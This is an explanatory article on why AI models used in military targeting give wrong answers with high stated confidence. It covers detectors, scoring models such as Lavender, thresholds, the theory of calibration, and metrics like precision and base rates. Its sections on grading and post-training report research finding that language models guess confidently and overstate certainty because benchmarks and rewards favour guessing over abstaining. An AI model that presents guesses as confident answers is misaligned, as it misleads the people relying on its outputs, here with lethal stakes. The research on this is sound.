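# Confident errors in AI models used for military targeting

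## What targeting models output and how they can be wrong

In 2021 an experimental US Air Force target recognition program was right about 25 percent of the time in a test but reported 90 percent confidence, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Armed forces use similar software to find possible targets in images, to score people and buildings as targets, and to draft plans for strikes. Many of these models attach a stated confidence to each answer, usually a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to express how likely the answer is to be right. A confident error is a wrong answer with a high stated confidence. A model is calibrated at 0.9 if nine in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence are right, and overconfident if fewer are.

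### From sensor to strike

The most detailed public account of how a military uses AI models to find targets is the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, which Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at that US Army corps, wrote in mid-2023. A satellite first takes an optical or radar image. A detector, which is a model that marks objects in an image with a box, a label and a confidence score, then searches the image. For a missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood, it might draw a box labelled "missile launcher, 0.87". The corps tested its detectors on common classes of equipment, including launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. A detector of this type can choose only among the classes its developers gave it, so it gives a vehicle outside the list the nearest label or no box at all.

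The detector's box appears on a shared map, where artillery intelligence officers and image analysts see it at the same time. Software overlays other information about the same spot, such as drone video, intercepted signals and database records of known sites. This process, called data fusion, can support the detector's label or cast doubt on it. Staff then check the detection against documents the commander has already approved, which set out the most valuable kinds of target, the standards a target must meet and how to attack each kind. Analysts accept or reject each detection, and developers use those decisions to improve later versions of the detector.

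Detections that pass go into a queue in order of priority. The software can also propose the weapon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target, compares nearby aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting* that once a person approves, the software sends the target data and the fire order straight to the artillery units. In a January 2023 exercise, the airborne corps ran the whole sequence with live ammunition. An artillery brigade in Nevada fired on targets that the corps had sent it, and a B-52 bombed a range in North Carolina.

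Buildings often become targets through campaign planning, which Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes. Intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into a war plan and then into orders for aircrews. A detector may never have examined the building, because its label may come from a record that somebody entered years earlier.

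### The Maven Smart System

The platform in most of these accounts is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. It is a decision-support system, meaning software that combines data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and at first used to sort drone video by computer. CSIS uses "Maven" for the wider programme, which also produces detectors, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays the detectors' output alongside other data. The version of the platform at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

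*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of Maven users doubled from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, and that the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war against Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

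The Maven Smart System combines several components, so its accuracy can't be assessed as if it were one model. It takes in the output of several detectors, uses an algorithm to rank the aircraft or guns available for a strike, and since late 2024 has included a language model. Sources disagree about how much the language model matters. Defense One argues that Anthropic's Claude did not itself recommend targets and served as an interface that linked the other modules. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. (He adds that the Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited other companies.) The two accounts may be closer than they appear, because an interface that takes a request in ordinary words and returns an ordered list of targets has in effect made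 a recommendation, whichever module did the ranking.

### Detectors, scoring models and language models

A detector identifies an object in an image, and an analyst can check its answer by looking at the same image. A scoring model takes records about a person or place and returns a number for how well that person or place fits the profile of a target. Israel's forces have reportedly used scoring models for both people and places. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* describes the Gospel, which selected and prioritised buildings and infrastructure, and Lavender, which picked out people and at one point listed 37,000 of them. Analysts received the resulting reports, and a more senior intelligence officer could confirm the strike.

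*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, shows how such a score might work in practice. The story is fictional, but Airwars bases it on technology that it says advanced militaries already use. An army scores every resident of a town from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing force, using call records, social media connections, messages on open platforms and sightings by face-recognition cameras. A man named Christo scores seven. This means a 70 percent chance that he is a fighter only if somebody has checked that about 70 percent of the people who score seven are fighters. Without that check, the score only ranks him as more likely to be a fighter than people with lower scores.

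Language models produce text. In a decision-support system, they translate messages, summarise reports, answer questions and propose "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans. They can also take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time, according to CSIS, whose sources for the claim include Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the US agency for imagery intelligence. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that in a US Air Force exercise, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in sixteen minutes. Some of the AI tools' ten would not have worked.

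A detector computes a confidence score as part of producing a label. A language model's summary or plan normally comes without one. If a user asks for a score, the model generates a figure such as "90 percent" by the same process as the rest of the text. Even without a score, fluent, definite wording can affect a reader much as a high score would.

### Thresholds

A detector may produce many candidate boxes for a large image, most of them with low scores, so the software hides boxes that score below a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold. Raising it generally reduces false positives, where the model labels a non-target as a target, but increases false negatives, where the model misses a real target.

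Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search area holds 100 launchers.

| Threshold | Boxes shown | Real launchers among them | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 88 | 78 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 63 | 60 | 3 | 40 |

Raising the confidence threshold can only remove boxes. Some of these contain trucks and farm machinery, as intended, but others contain launchers photographed at a bad angle or half covered by a net. The model gave both groups middling scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Only a better model or more information about each box can reduce both false alarms and missed launchers at the same time.

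The right cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A commander whose troops are under missile fire may accept 30 wrong boxes, which analysts can reject, to avoid missing 40 launchers. Near a town, where a wrong box could endanger civilians, the commander may accept fewer. The cut-off also depends on analysts' time, because someone must examine every extra box. The airborne corps runs an exercise called "1000 Decisions an hour" that deliberately loads analysts with thousands of detections.

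The system in the Airwars story classifies everyone with a score of seven or more as a member of the opposing force, and Christo narrowly meets that cut-off. A cut-off of eight would have excluded him, along with any real fighters who scored seven.

A confidence threshold is a poor defence against confident errors because it filters detections by the same score that is wrong. If the detector labels a fuel truck as a launcher with a confidence of 0.97, the truck stays on the screen at every setting in the table. A stricter threshold can even make the error harder for a reviewer to notice, because it removes more of the doubtful detections and leaves the truck in a list that is mostly right.

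### Where the error enters

A strike on the wrong object can start with an error in a record, in recognition or in inference, and each kind of error needs a different remedy.

Sometimes the information is wrong before a model processes it. A sensor develops a fault, a phone is registered to one man but carried by his brother, or a building changes use and nobody updates the file. In one such case, according to Just Security, a US target record still labelled a school in Minab, Iran, as part of a military base. Software may correctly rank such a record, match it with a munition and draw up an order, even though the record is wrong.

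In a recognition error, the model mislabels sound data. Older weapons also made this error. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts how a US Patriot air-defence system identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The American crew acted on that identification and killed both men aboard. Patriot used hand-written rules, while a modern detector uses patterns learned from examples, but the type of error is the same because the sensor worked and the system misidentified a real object.

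The remaining kind of error is a false conclusion drawn from correct observations. In the Airwars story, a drone's software reports trucks at a disused community centre and four people loading large boxes or crates. The analyst infers that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks, but the picture doesn't show what is inside. The file on Christo has the same weakness. About 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army, he has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have recorded him near one of its bases three times. All of this could be true of a fighter, but it could equally be true of a baker who has a cousin in the army and drives past the base on his delivery route.

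A confidence score applies only to the step that produced it. A detector computes its score from the pixels, using what it learned in training. Fog or a poor angle may lower the score, but an outdated record will not, because the detector does not use the record. The detector may correctly label a school "building" with a score of 0.99, but that score does not indicate who is inside.

Recognition errors are the kind of error that a detector's score can in principle reveal. In a well-calibrated model, they occur mostly in low-scored boxes, where a threshold or a careful analyst can catch them, but an overconfident model gives many of them high scores.

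A detector's score doesn't cover inferences drawn from what it detects, so a score of 0.95 for "crate" doesn't measure how likely the crate is to contain weapons. A scoring model does score the inference itself, such as whether a person is a fighter. But it learns from examples that people labelled, and if they labelled them carelessly, it can give high scores to the wrong people with no outward sign of error.

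Errors also compound across the steps. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, which the AI Now Institute produced with Airwars, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes military AI as different algorithms "chained together", each with flaws that feed into the next. If the record, the recognition and the inference are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The analyst may still see only the detector's score of 0.9. Real errors are seldom independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and nobody can work it out from the detector's score.

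### Hallucination and confident misclassification

A confident misclassification is a recognition error in which the model gives a real object the wrong label with a high score, like the fuel truck marked "launcher, 0.97." A hallucination is output that the input or the facts do not support. A detector hallucinates when it marks a launcher on bare ground. A language model hallucinates when its summary includes an intercepted call that is not in the file, or when its translation adds a threat that the sender never wrote. Airwars warns of such hallucinations in the software that translates and classifies Christo's social media posts.

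Hallucinations and confident errors can both put a non-target on a target list, but a hallucination is not always a confident error. If a detector draws a box on bare ground with a confidence score of 0.2, the box is a hallucination, but almost any threshold removes it. Hallucinated text is harder to filter because it usually has no score to set a threshold on.

Misclassified objects and invented records also call for different checks. To check a misclassified truck, an analyst can enlarge the image, send a drone or wait for the next satellite pass. To expose an invented phone call, the analyst has to search the original records and find that it is missing. The analyst in the Airwars story has three minutes to review all the evidence on Christo and does not speak the dialect he writes in.

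## Theory: why trained models give high confidence to wrong answers

A detector's stated confidence comes from a formula whose only inputs are numbers that the detector itself has computed. For each object, the detector's neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic with adjustable weights) produces one raw score per class. Most classifiers convert these scores with a formula called softmax, which raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The outputs are positive and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. If "launcher" has the score a and "truck" has the score b, then:

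confidence in "launcher" = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The model's confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 and a gap of 6 gives 0.998, whether the object is actually a launcher or a truck. In an overconfident model, the gaps are wider than its accuracy justifies.

### How training widens the gaps

Developers train a network by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its weights to reduce cross-entropy loss. For one picture, the loss is −log(p), where p is the network's confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13, and a confidence of 0.998 gives a loss of 0.002. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training can keep reducing it after the network has labelled every training picture correctly. The easiest way to reduce it further is to make all the scores larger. Doubling them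 turns a gap of 2 between two labels' scores into a gap of 4, which raises the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing which label the network chooses.

A network can become overconfident by memorising the labels of ambiguous training pictures. Suppose that seven in ten blurred shapes of a certain kind are launchers and the rest are trucks. A network that has to give all such shapes the same confidence of being a launcher minimises its average loss at 0.7, which is the calibrated answer. A large network can achieve a lower loss on the training set by memorising each picture and giving its correct label a confidence near 1. Given a new shape of this kind, it may again report a confidence near 1, although it can't be right more than about seven times in ten.

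Cross-entropy favours calibrated answers on pictures the network has not memorised, but overconfident answers on pictures it has. Developers can limit this overconfidence by stopping training early or by adding a penalty for large weights, a form of regularisation. The penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration, so a team that tunes only for accuracy can still end up with an overconfident model.

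### Small models are overconfident too

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is also overconfident. Many researchers had blamed overconfidence on network size, because memorising takes a large network. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement of an object by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a confidence with the two-class formula above. In the proof, it is overconfident even though the data follow a logistic formula and the number of examples, n, is much larger than the number of measurements, d.

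Even so, at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, the fitted model was right less often than its confidence implied. This gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. The gap arises because the weights fit some of the chance variation in the sample, which makes them too large and points them in a slightly wrong direction. If the direction is right but the weights are 10 percent too large, the model assigns 0.90 to objects whose true probability is 0.88. An error in direction lowers the true probability further.

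The proof covers only models without regularisation and assumes that n and d grow together. If d stays fixed while n grows, classical theory predicts that the model will be overconfident about as often as underconfident. Bai and colleagues also constructed a classifier that is underconfident at some confidence levels, using a different formula in place of the logistic one. Their results show that overconfidence doesn't require a huge network, but not that every classifier is overconfident. An error proportional to d/n may also be small for a model with plenty of data.

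### Inputs far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied what happens when new pictures don't resemble the training pictures. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and many image networks consist of ReLUs and weighted sums. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, each class score is a linear function of the input, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values.

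Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a growing number α moves the input outwards in a straight line. Because there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually crosses its last boundary and stays in one region. There, each class score changes at its own constant rate as α grows, and the class with the highest rate pulls steadily ahead. If "launcher" gains 0.5 on "truck" for each unit of α, 12 units widen the gap by 6. For almost any starting picture, even random noise, the model's confidence approaches 1 as α grows.

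The result also rules out some simple fixes. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the scores by a constant, only means that α must be larger before the confidence gets close to 1. A confidence threshold can't catch these answers either, because their confidence is so high. Hein and colleagues prove that a different design, the radial basis function network, divides its confidence almost equally among the classes when the input is far from all its stored examples. It computes its scores from the distance between the input and those examples.

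Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so a real image can't be scaled up without limit. To test how much this matters, they scaled up noise until ordinary networks gave it 99.9 percent confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. On nearly all of these images, the confidence stayed above 95 percent. The theorem also depends on linear regions. Many newer vision models are transformers, which rescale their internal values at each layer, so the argument about growing α does not apply to them as it stands. They can still be overconfident for the other reasons in this section.

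### Objects outside the list of classes

Even a clear photograph can be an unfamiliar input if it shows a vehicle that the developers left out of the model's list of classes. Softmax divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, so no part of it can stand for "something else".

Suppose a classifier knows four classes. It gives a real launcher a score of 9 for "launcher" and 3 for each of the other classes, which softmax converts to a confidence of 0.993 in "launcher". It then sees a mobile crane, which doesn't closely resemble any of the four, and gives it −3 for "launcher" and −9 for each of the others. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, and these haven't changed, so the confidence is again 0.993. All four scores for the crane were low, which suggested that it might not belong to any of the classes, but softmax discards that information.

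A detector can leave an object unlabelled by drawing no box around it, but it learns what background looks like from the fields, roads and roofs in its training images. If those images contain no cranes, the detector may label a crane as a launcher with high confidence, because a crane looks more like a launcher than like a field.

Developers can also train a network to give low confidence to images that fit none of its listed classes. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images, and it worked well for noise but poorly for things that resemble the listed classes. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then showed it letters, each of which it had to call a digit. Its average confidence on the letters was 0.82 with ordinary training and 0.75 with the special training. For a targeting model, the similar-looking objects matter most, because a crane truck is easier to mistake for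 a launcher than static is.

Another approach is to add a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested one for the US Navy and Air Force on networks that recognise ten kinds of military vehicle in radar images. The alarm compares the network's internal description of a new image with those of the training images and goes off if none of them is close. It flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise. But in the four networks they examined closely, it also flagged between 48 and 92 percent of a set of simulated radar images that the networks classified well, and only 16 to 32 percent of a set of real radar images on which the networks did worse. An alarm of this kind detects unusual images, which are not always the ones the network mislabels.

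### Shortcuts

A network can also be wrong about a vehicle that is on its list. Training reduces the loss using any feature that helps distinguish the vehicles in the training pictures, not just their shape. If most of the launchers in the training set stand on sand and most of the trucks on asphalt, the network can lower its loss by learning to recognise sand, which researchers call shortcut learning. This produces confident errors because sand was a reliable cue throughout training, so training gave it a large weight. The network then scores a truck parked on sand much higher as "launcher" than as "truck".

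The radar networks of Rainey and colleagues probably had this problem. They were trained on simulated images, which had plainer backgrounds than real ones. Networks trained on the clean simulations got only 11 to 26 percent of real images right. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the training images, the figure rose to between 73 and 92 percent. The researchers presume that noise makes the background and individual pixels useless as cues, which forces the network to rely on larger features of the vehicle, but they did not test this separately. They also chose the amount of noise by testing on the same real images, so the higher figures are somewhat inflated.

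Viewing angle can work as a shortcut in the same way. The networks were trained on images taken from about 15 degrees above the horizon, where vehicles cast long radar shadows. At 30 degrees the shadows are shorter, and accuracy fell although the vehicle types were familiar. Adding varied backgrounds and angles to the training set removes the shortcuts that developers have thought of. A network may still learn others, and ordinary testing will not reveal them if the test images come from the same collection as the training images and have the same sandy backgrounds.

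### When words override the image

Vision-language models, which produce text about images, also learn shortcuts from their training text. They choose each word partly from the image and partly from which words usually go together, an influence called the language prior. Suppose that descriptions of airfields in the training text mention aircraft 20 times as often as empty runways. The model is then given an image of an empty runway, and the evidence in the image favours "empty" by 5 to 1. If the model multiplies the two ratios (20 × 1/5), it favours aircraft by 4 to 1, a confidence of 0.8 in aircraft that are not there.

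Combining evidence with prior expectations is sound in principle and helps when an image is poor. It causes errors when those expectations come from text about other places and times, or when the model gives the image too little weight.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a frequent association in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the prompt. In one example, a prompt asks whether a description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein and states that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because its training text so often links him with relativity. In this theory, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more common the misleading association was in training than the correct one.

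The theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because one of its premises is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two candidates. That amounts to assuming that the model ignores the decisive clue. The experiments are better evidence. Hu and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong scientist even when they answered correctly about each relevant fact separately, so missing knowledge can't be the whole cause. Error rates differed greatly between models, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. All these tests used text alone, so they support the account of images only by analogy.

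### Why language models produce falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, is the most influential account of the errors a model makes when it lacks the knowledge to answer. The researchers begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, and ask whether a model would produce falsehoods even if that text contained none. To find out, they compare the task of generating a statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random plausible errors.

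Any language model can serve as a judge in this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the set of plausible errors and V the set of valid statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

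The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For example, a person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of the training text those statements make up. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if there were a difference, the model could reduce its loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

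The factor of 2 arises because each error that the judge wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Each such error therefore adds at least twice as much to the rate of false output as to the rate of misjudgement. Valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects also count, because the model has given them too little probability and, if δ is small, most of the missing probability has gone to falsehoods.

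A model that can't tell true statements from false ones on a subject will produce false statements about it. This links hallucination to ordinary classification error, including the kind that image models make. A model can learn grammar and spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it has to have seen each one in training, and seeing it once may not be enough. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Military records contain many one-off facts of this type, such as who commanded a small unit in a given month.

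The mathematics depends on a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework on which this work builds, a fact is a statement that belongs to the source of the training text. By this definition, a model that learned from an outdated target file, such as the one on the school in Minab, would not be hallucinating when it repeated the file's error.

### Grading that rewards guesses

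After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it useful and accurate. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose among versions of a model, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

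Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point.

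Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on four leading models of late 2025. They had each model answer factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from about 28 to 9 percent of all questions, but also reduced right answers from 71 to 61 percent. The abstaining version would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but it scored higher when each wrong answer lost a point.

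In the same experiment, when the questions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models scored below zero without the double check. They would have scored higher by never answering. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough, so telling a model the penalty for an error does not ensure that it can judge its own chance of being right.

### What post-training does to calibration

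Post-training can also worsen a model's calibration. After pretraining, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was weaker after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

Training for reward can make a model overconfident. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 0.7 probability of being right and answer B has a 0.3 probability. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of exactly 0.7. If the reward is one point for a right answer, a model that picks A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while one that always picks A earns 0.7. Training for reward therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 1, even though A is right only 70 percent of the time.

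The people or models that assign rewards can add to the problem. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that rewarding long and confident answers leads models to invent details. Post-training need not have these effects, because a reward that depended on the accuracy of the model's stated confidence would discourage confident errors.

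### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that the root of the problem is the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, rather than incentives. They say a transformer only continues patterns of text. It has to produce some continuation, and it has no internal sign that it has passed from fact into fiction. On this view, better grading changes the style of the output but doesn't remove the cause. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured body of facts and blocks any it can't confirm.

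Part of this argument is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and models can learn when to produce it. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. The external check is useful where a complete and current body of facts exists. A target database is often incomplete and out of date, and a checker that relied on outdated data would confirm the error.

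*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not test their effects separately. The distinction matters in practice because changing how models are graded can't supply missing knowledge.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when they are uncertain. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) accepts that abstention prevents hallucinations but proves that, for some problems, the set of answers a system can guarantee may be very small. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) quantifies the drawback of abstaining and points out that calibration does not mean a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that reports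 0.6 confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify which answers to withhold.

Real models do better than that, but not by enough for abstention to work well. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25 percent of the time and whose confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To bring its errors down to 5 percent, the model had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers, or 39 of the 75 it got right in every 100. A military user who needs the information may refuse to lose that many right answers and lower the threshold again.

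Yona and colleagues propose that a model should state its uncertainty in words instead of either answering without qualification or declining to answer. This would help with answers that the model is uncertain about and would change if asked again, but not with wrong answers that it repeats every time with high internal confidence. The only remedy they see for those errors is giving the model more knowledge.

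## Measurement: error rates, calibration and base rates

To check whether a model is overconfident, testers compare its answers with the truth over many cases. The simplest summary of the results is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy can be badly misleading for targeting models because most of what they examine is not a target.

### What an accuracy figure hides

Suppose that a model examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers, along with 99 other objects. A confusion matrix, which is a table that compares the model's answers with the truth, looks like this:

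| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Something else | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

The model classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 98.9 percent. A useless model that never flagged anything would score 99 percent, because it would misclassify only the 100 launchers.

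Other ratios from the same table are more informative. Sensitivity, also called recall or probability of detection, is the share of real targets that the model flags, here 90 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 90 out of 189, or 48 percent. An "error rate", such as the 10 percent reported for Lavender, could mean the share of flags that are wrong (52 percent in this example), the share of real targets that the model misses (10 percent), or the share of non-targets that it flags (1 percent).

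Research on recognising vehicles in radar images has often left false positives out of its main results. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes how the field moved from reporting detection and false-alarm probabilities to mostly accuracy and average precision. The field's classic dataset, MSTAR, includes a decoy object, but *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) notes that the vast majority of studies leave it out. If a test contains only targets, accuracy is the share of military vehicles that the model names correctly, and does not measure how often the model would flag a tractor as a target. According to the same paper, the backgrounds in MSTAR's training and test images are so alike that a system can score well even when the vehicle is absent from the image.

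### Base rates

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the model examines. If s is sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, then:

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table below applies the same model, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false-positive rate, to 10,000 objects in three areas.

| Real targets | True flags | False flags | Precision |
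|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |

The model is equally good at telling launchers from other objects in all three areas. Its precision falls because, as launchers become rarer, it raises fewer true flags while the number of false flags stays nearly constant. With 100 launchers, it could reach 90 percent precision only by raising 10 false flags instead of 99, which would require cutting its false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent.

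The same arithmetic applies to models that score people. If the 10,000 objects are the residents of a town and 100 of them are fighters, the model puts 90 fighters and 99 civilians on its list. Whether this precision of 48 percent is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to, such as a minute of review by an analyst or a strike.

Precision measured in a test can therefore be far higher than precision in the field. If half the objects in the test are launchers, the same model has a precision of 99 percent. Such a test can reasonably estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but its precision figure applies only where half of all objects are launchers.

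### False alarms per square kilometre

The false-positive rate requires a count of non-targets, which isn't available when a detector searches whole images. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, asks how many non-objects there are in an empty image. Testers can instead divide the number of false alarms by the area searched.

*Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (Palm, Alves and colleagues, 2022) describes software for detecting military vehicles hidden in a Swedish forest. The software combined several radar images of the forest to predict how the ground would look without vehicles, then marked the places where a new image differed from that prediction. It found 97 percent of the vehicles, with 0.11 false alarms per square kilometre. Each image covered 6 square kilometres and contained 25 vehicles, so these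 rates imply about 24 true detections and 0.7 false ones per image, a precision of 97 percent. If the 25 vehicles were scattered over 1,000 square kilometres, the same rates would give about 24 true detections and 110 false alarms, a precision of 18 percent.

One common measure of false alarms for small infrared targets divides the total area of false detections by the area of the image. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) points out that this can undercount small false alarms and over-penalise large ones. The number of false alarms per image is a better guide to workload, because an analyst has to check every false alarm, whatever its size.

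A model can also have a high detection probability and still mislabel what it detects. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (2024) uses rules that the US Office of Naval Research set for a competition on finding unexploded ordnance. Under these rules, a munition counted as detected even if the model named the wrong type, and a separate metric measured the share of detected munitions that the model named correctly.

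### When a box counts as correct

A detector's box rarely fits an object exactly, so testers need a rule for deciding whether the detector has found the object. They usually divide the area the detector's box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover, a ratio known as intersection over union. A box typically counts as correct if its label is right and the ratio is at least 0.5. Each real object can count only once, as *Zephyron* (2026) specifies, so a second box on the same launcher is a false positive.

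The 0.5 rule penalizes small position errors heavily when the object is small. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studies infrared drone images in which some people are only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If the detector's box is the right size but two pixels too far to one side and one pixel too low, it shares 22 pixels with the true box. The two boxes together cover 74 pixels, so the ratio of shared to total area is 0.30. Because this is below 0.5, the test records a false positive and a missed person, although the box is clearly on the person. For an object eight times as wide and high, the same shift gives a ratio of 0.87.

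Zhang and Su looked at boxes that failed the 0.5 overlap rule and had no other person they might have matched. When judged by distance instead of overlap, 84 percent of them were correct, though the share depends on the cut-off chosen for distance. Marking good detections as wrong also makes a calibrated detector look overconfident. If developers then train the detector to match those results, they push its confidence too low.

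Some testers instead require the centre of the box to lie within a fixed distance of the object's centre. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) uses limits of 0.5 to 4 metres. A limit in metres may suit targeting better than a ratio, because crews aim many weapons at map coordinates.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's results as average precision. They lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against sensitivity, and measure the area under the curve. They often then average over all classes, which *LFA* (2026) warns can mask individual missed objects. Average precision also doesn't describe the detector at the threshold its users have chosen. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues point out in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* that this measure is highest when the threshold is zero and the screen is full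 of low-confidence boxes.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, testers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0.9 to 1. For each bin, they compare the average stated confidence with the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The point for the Air Force program that reported 90 percent confidence and was right 25 percent of the time would be far below the diagonal.

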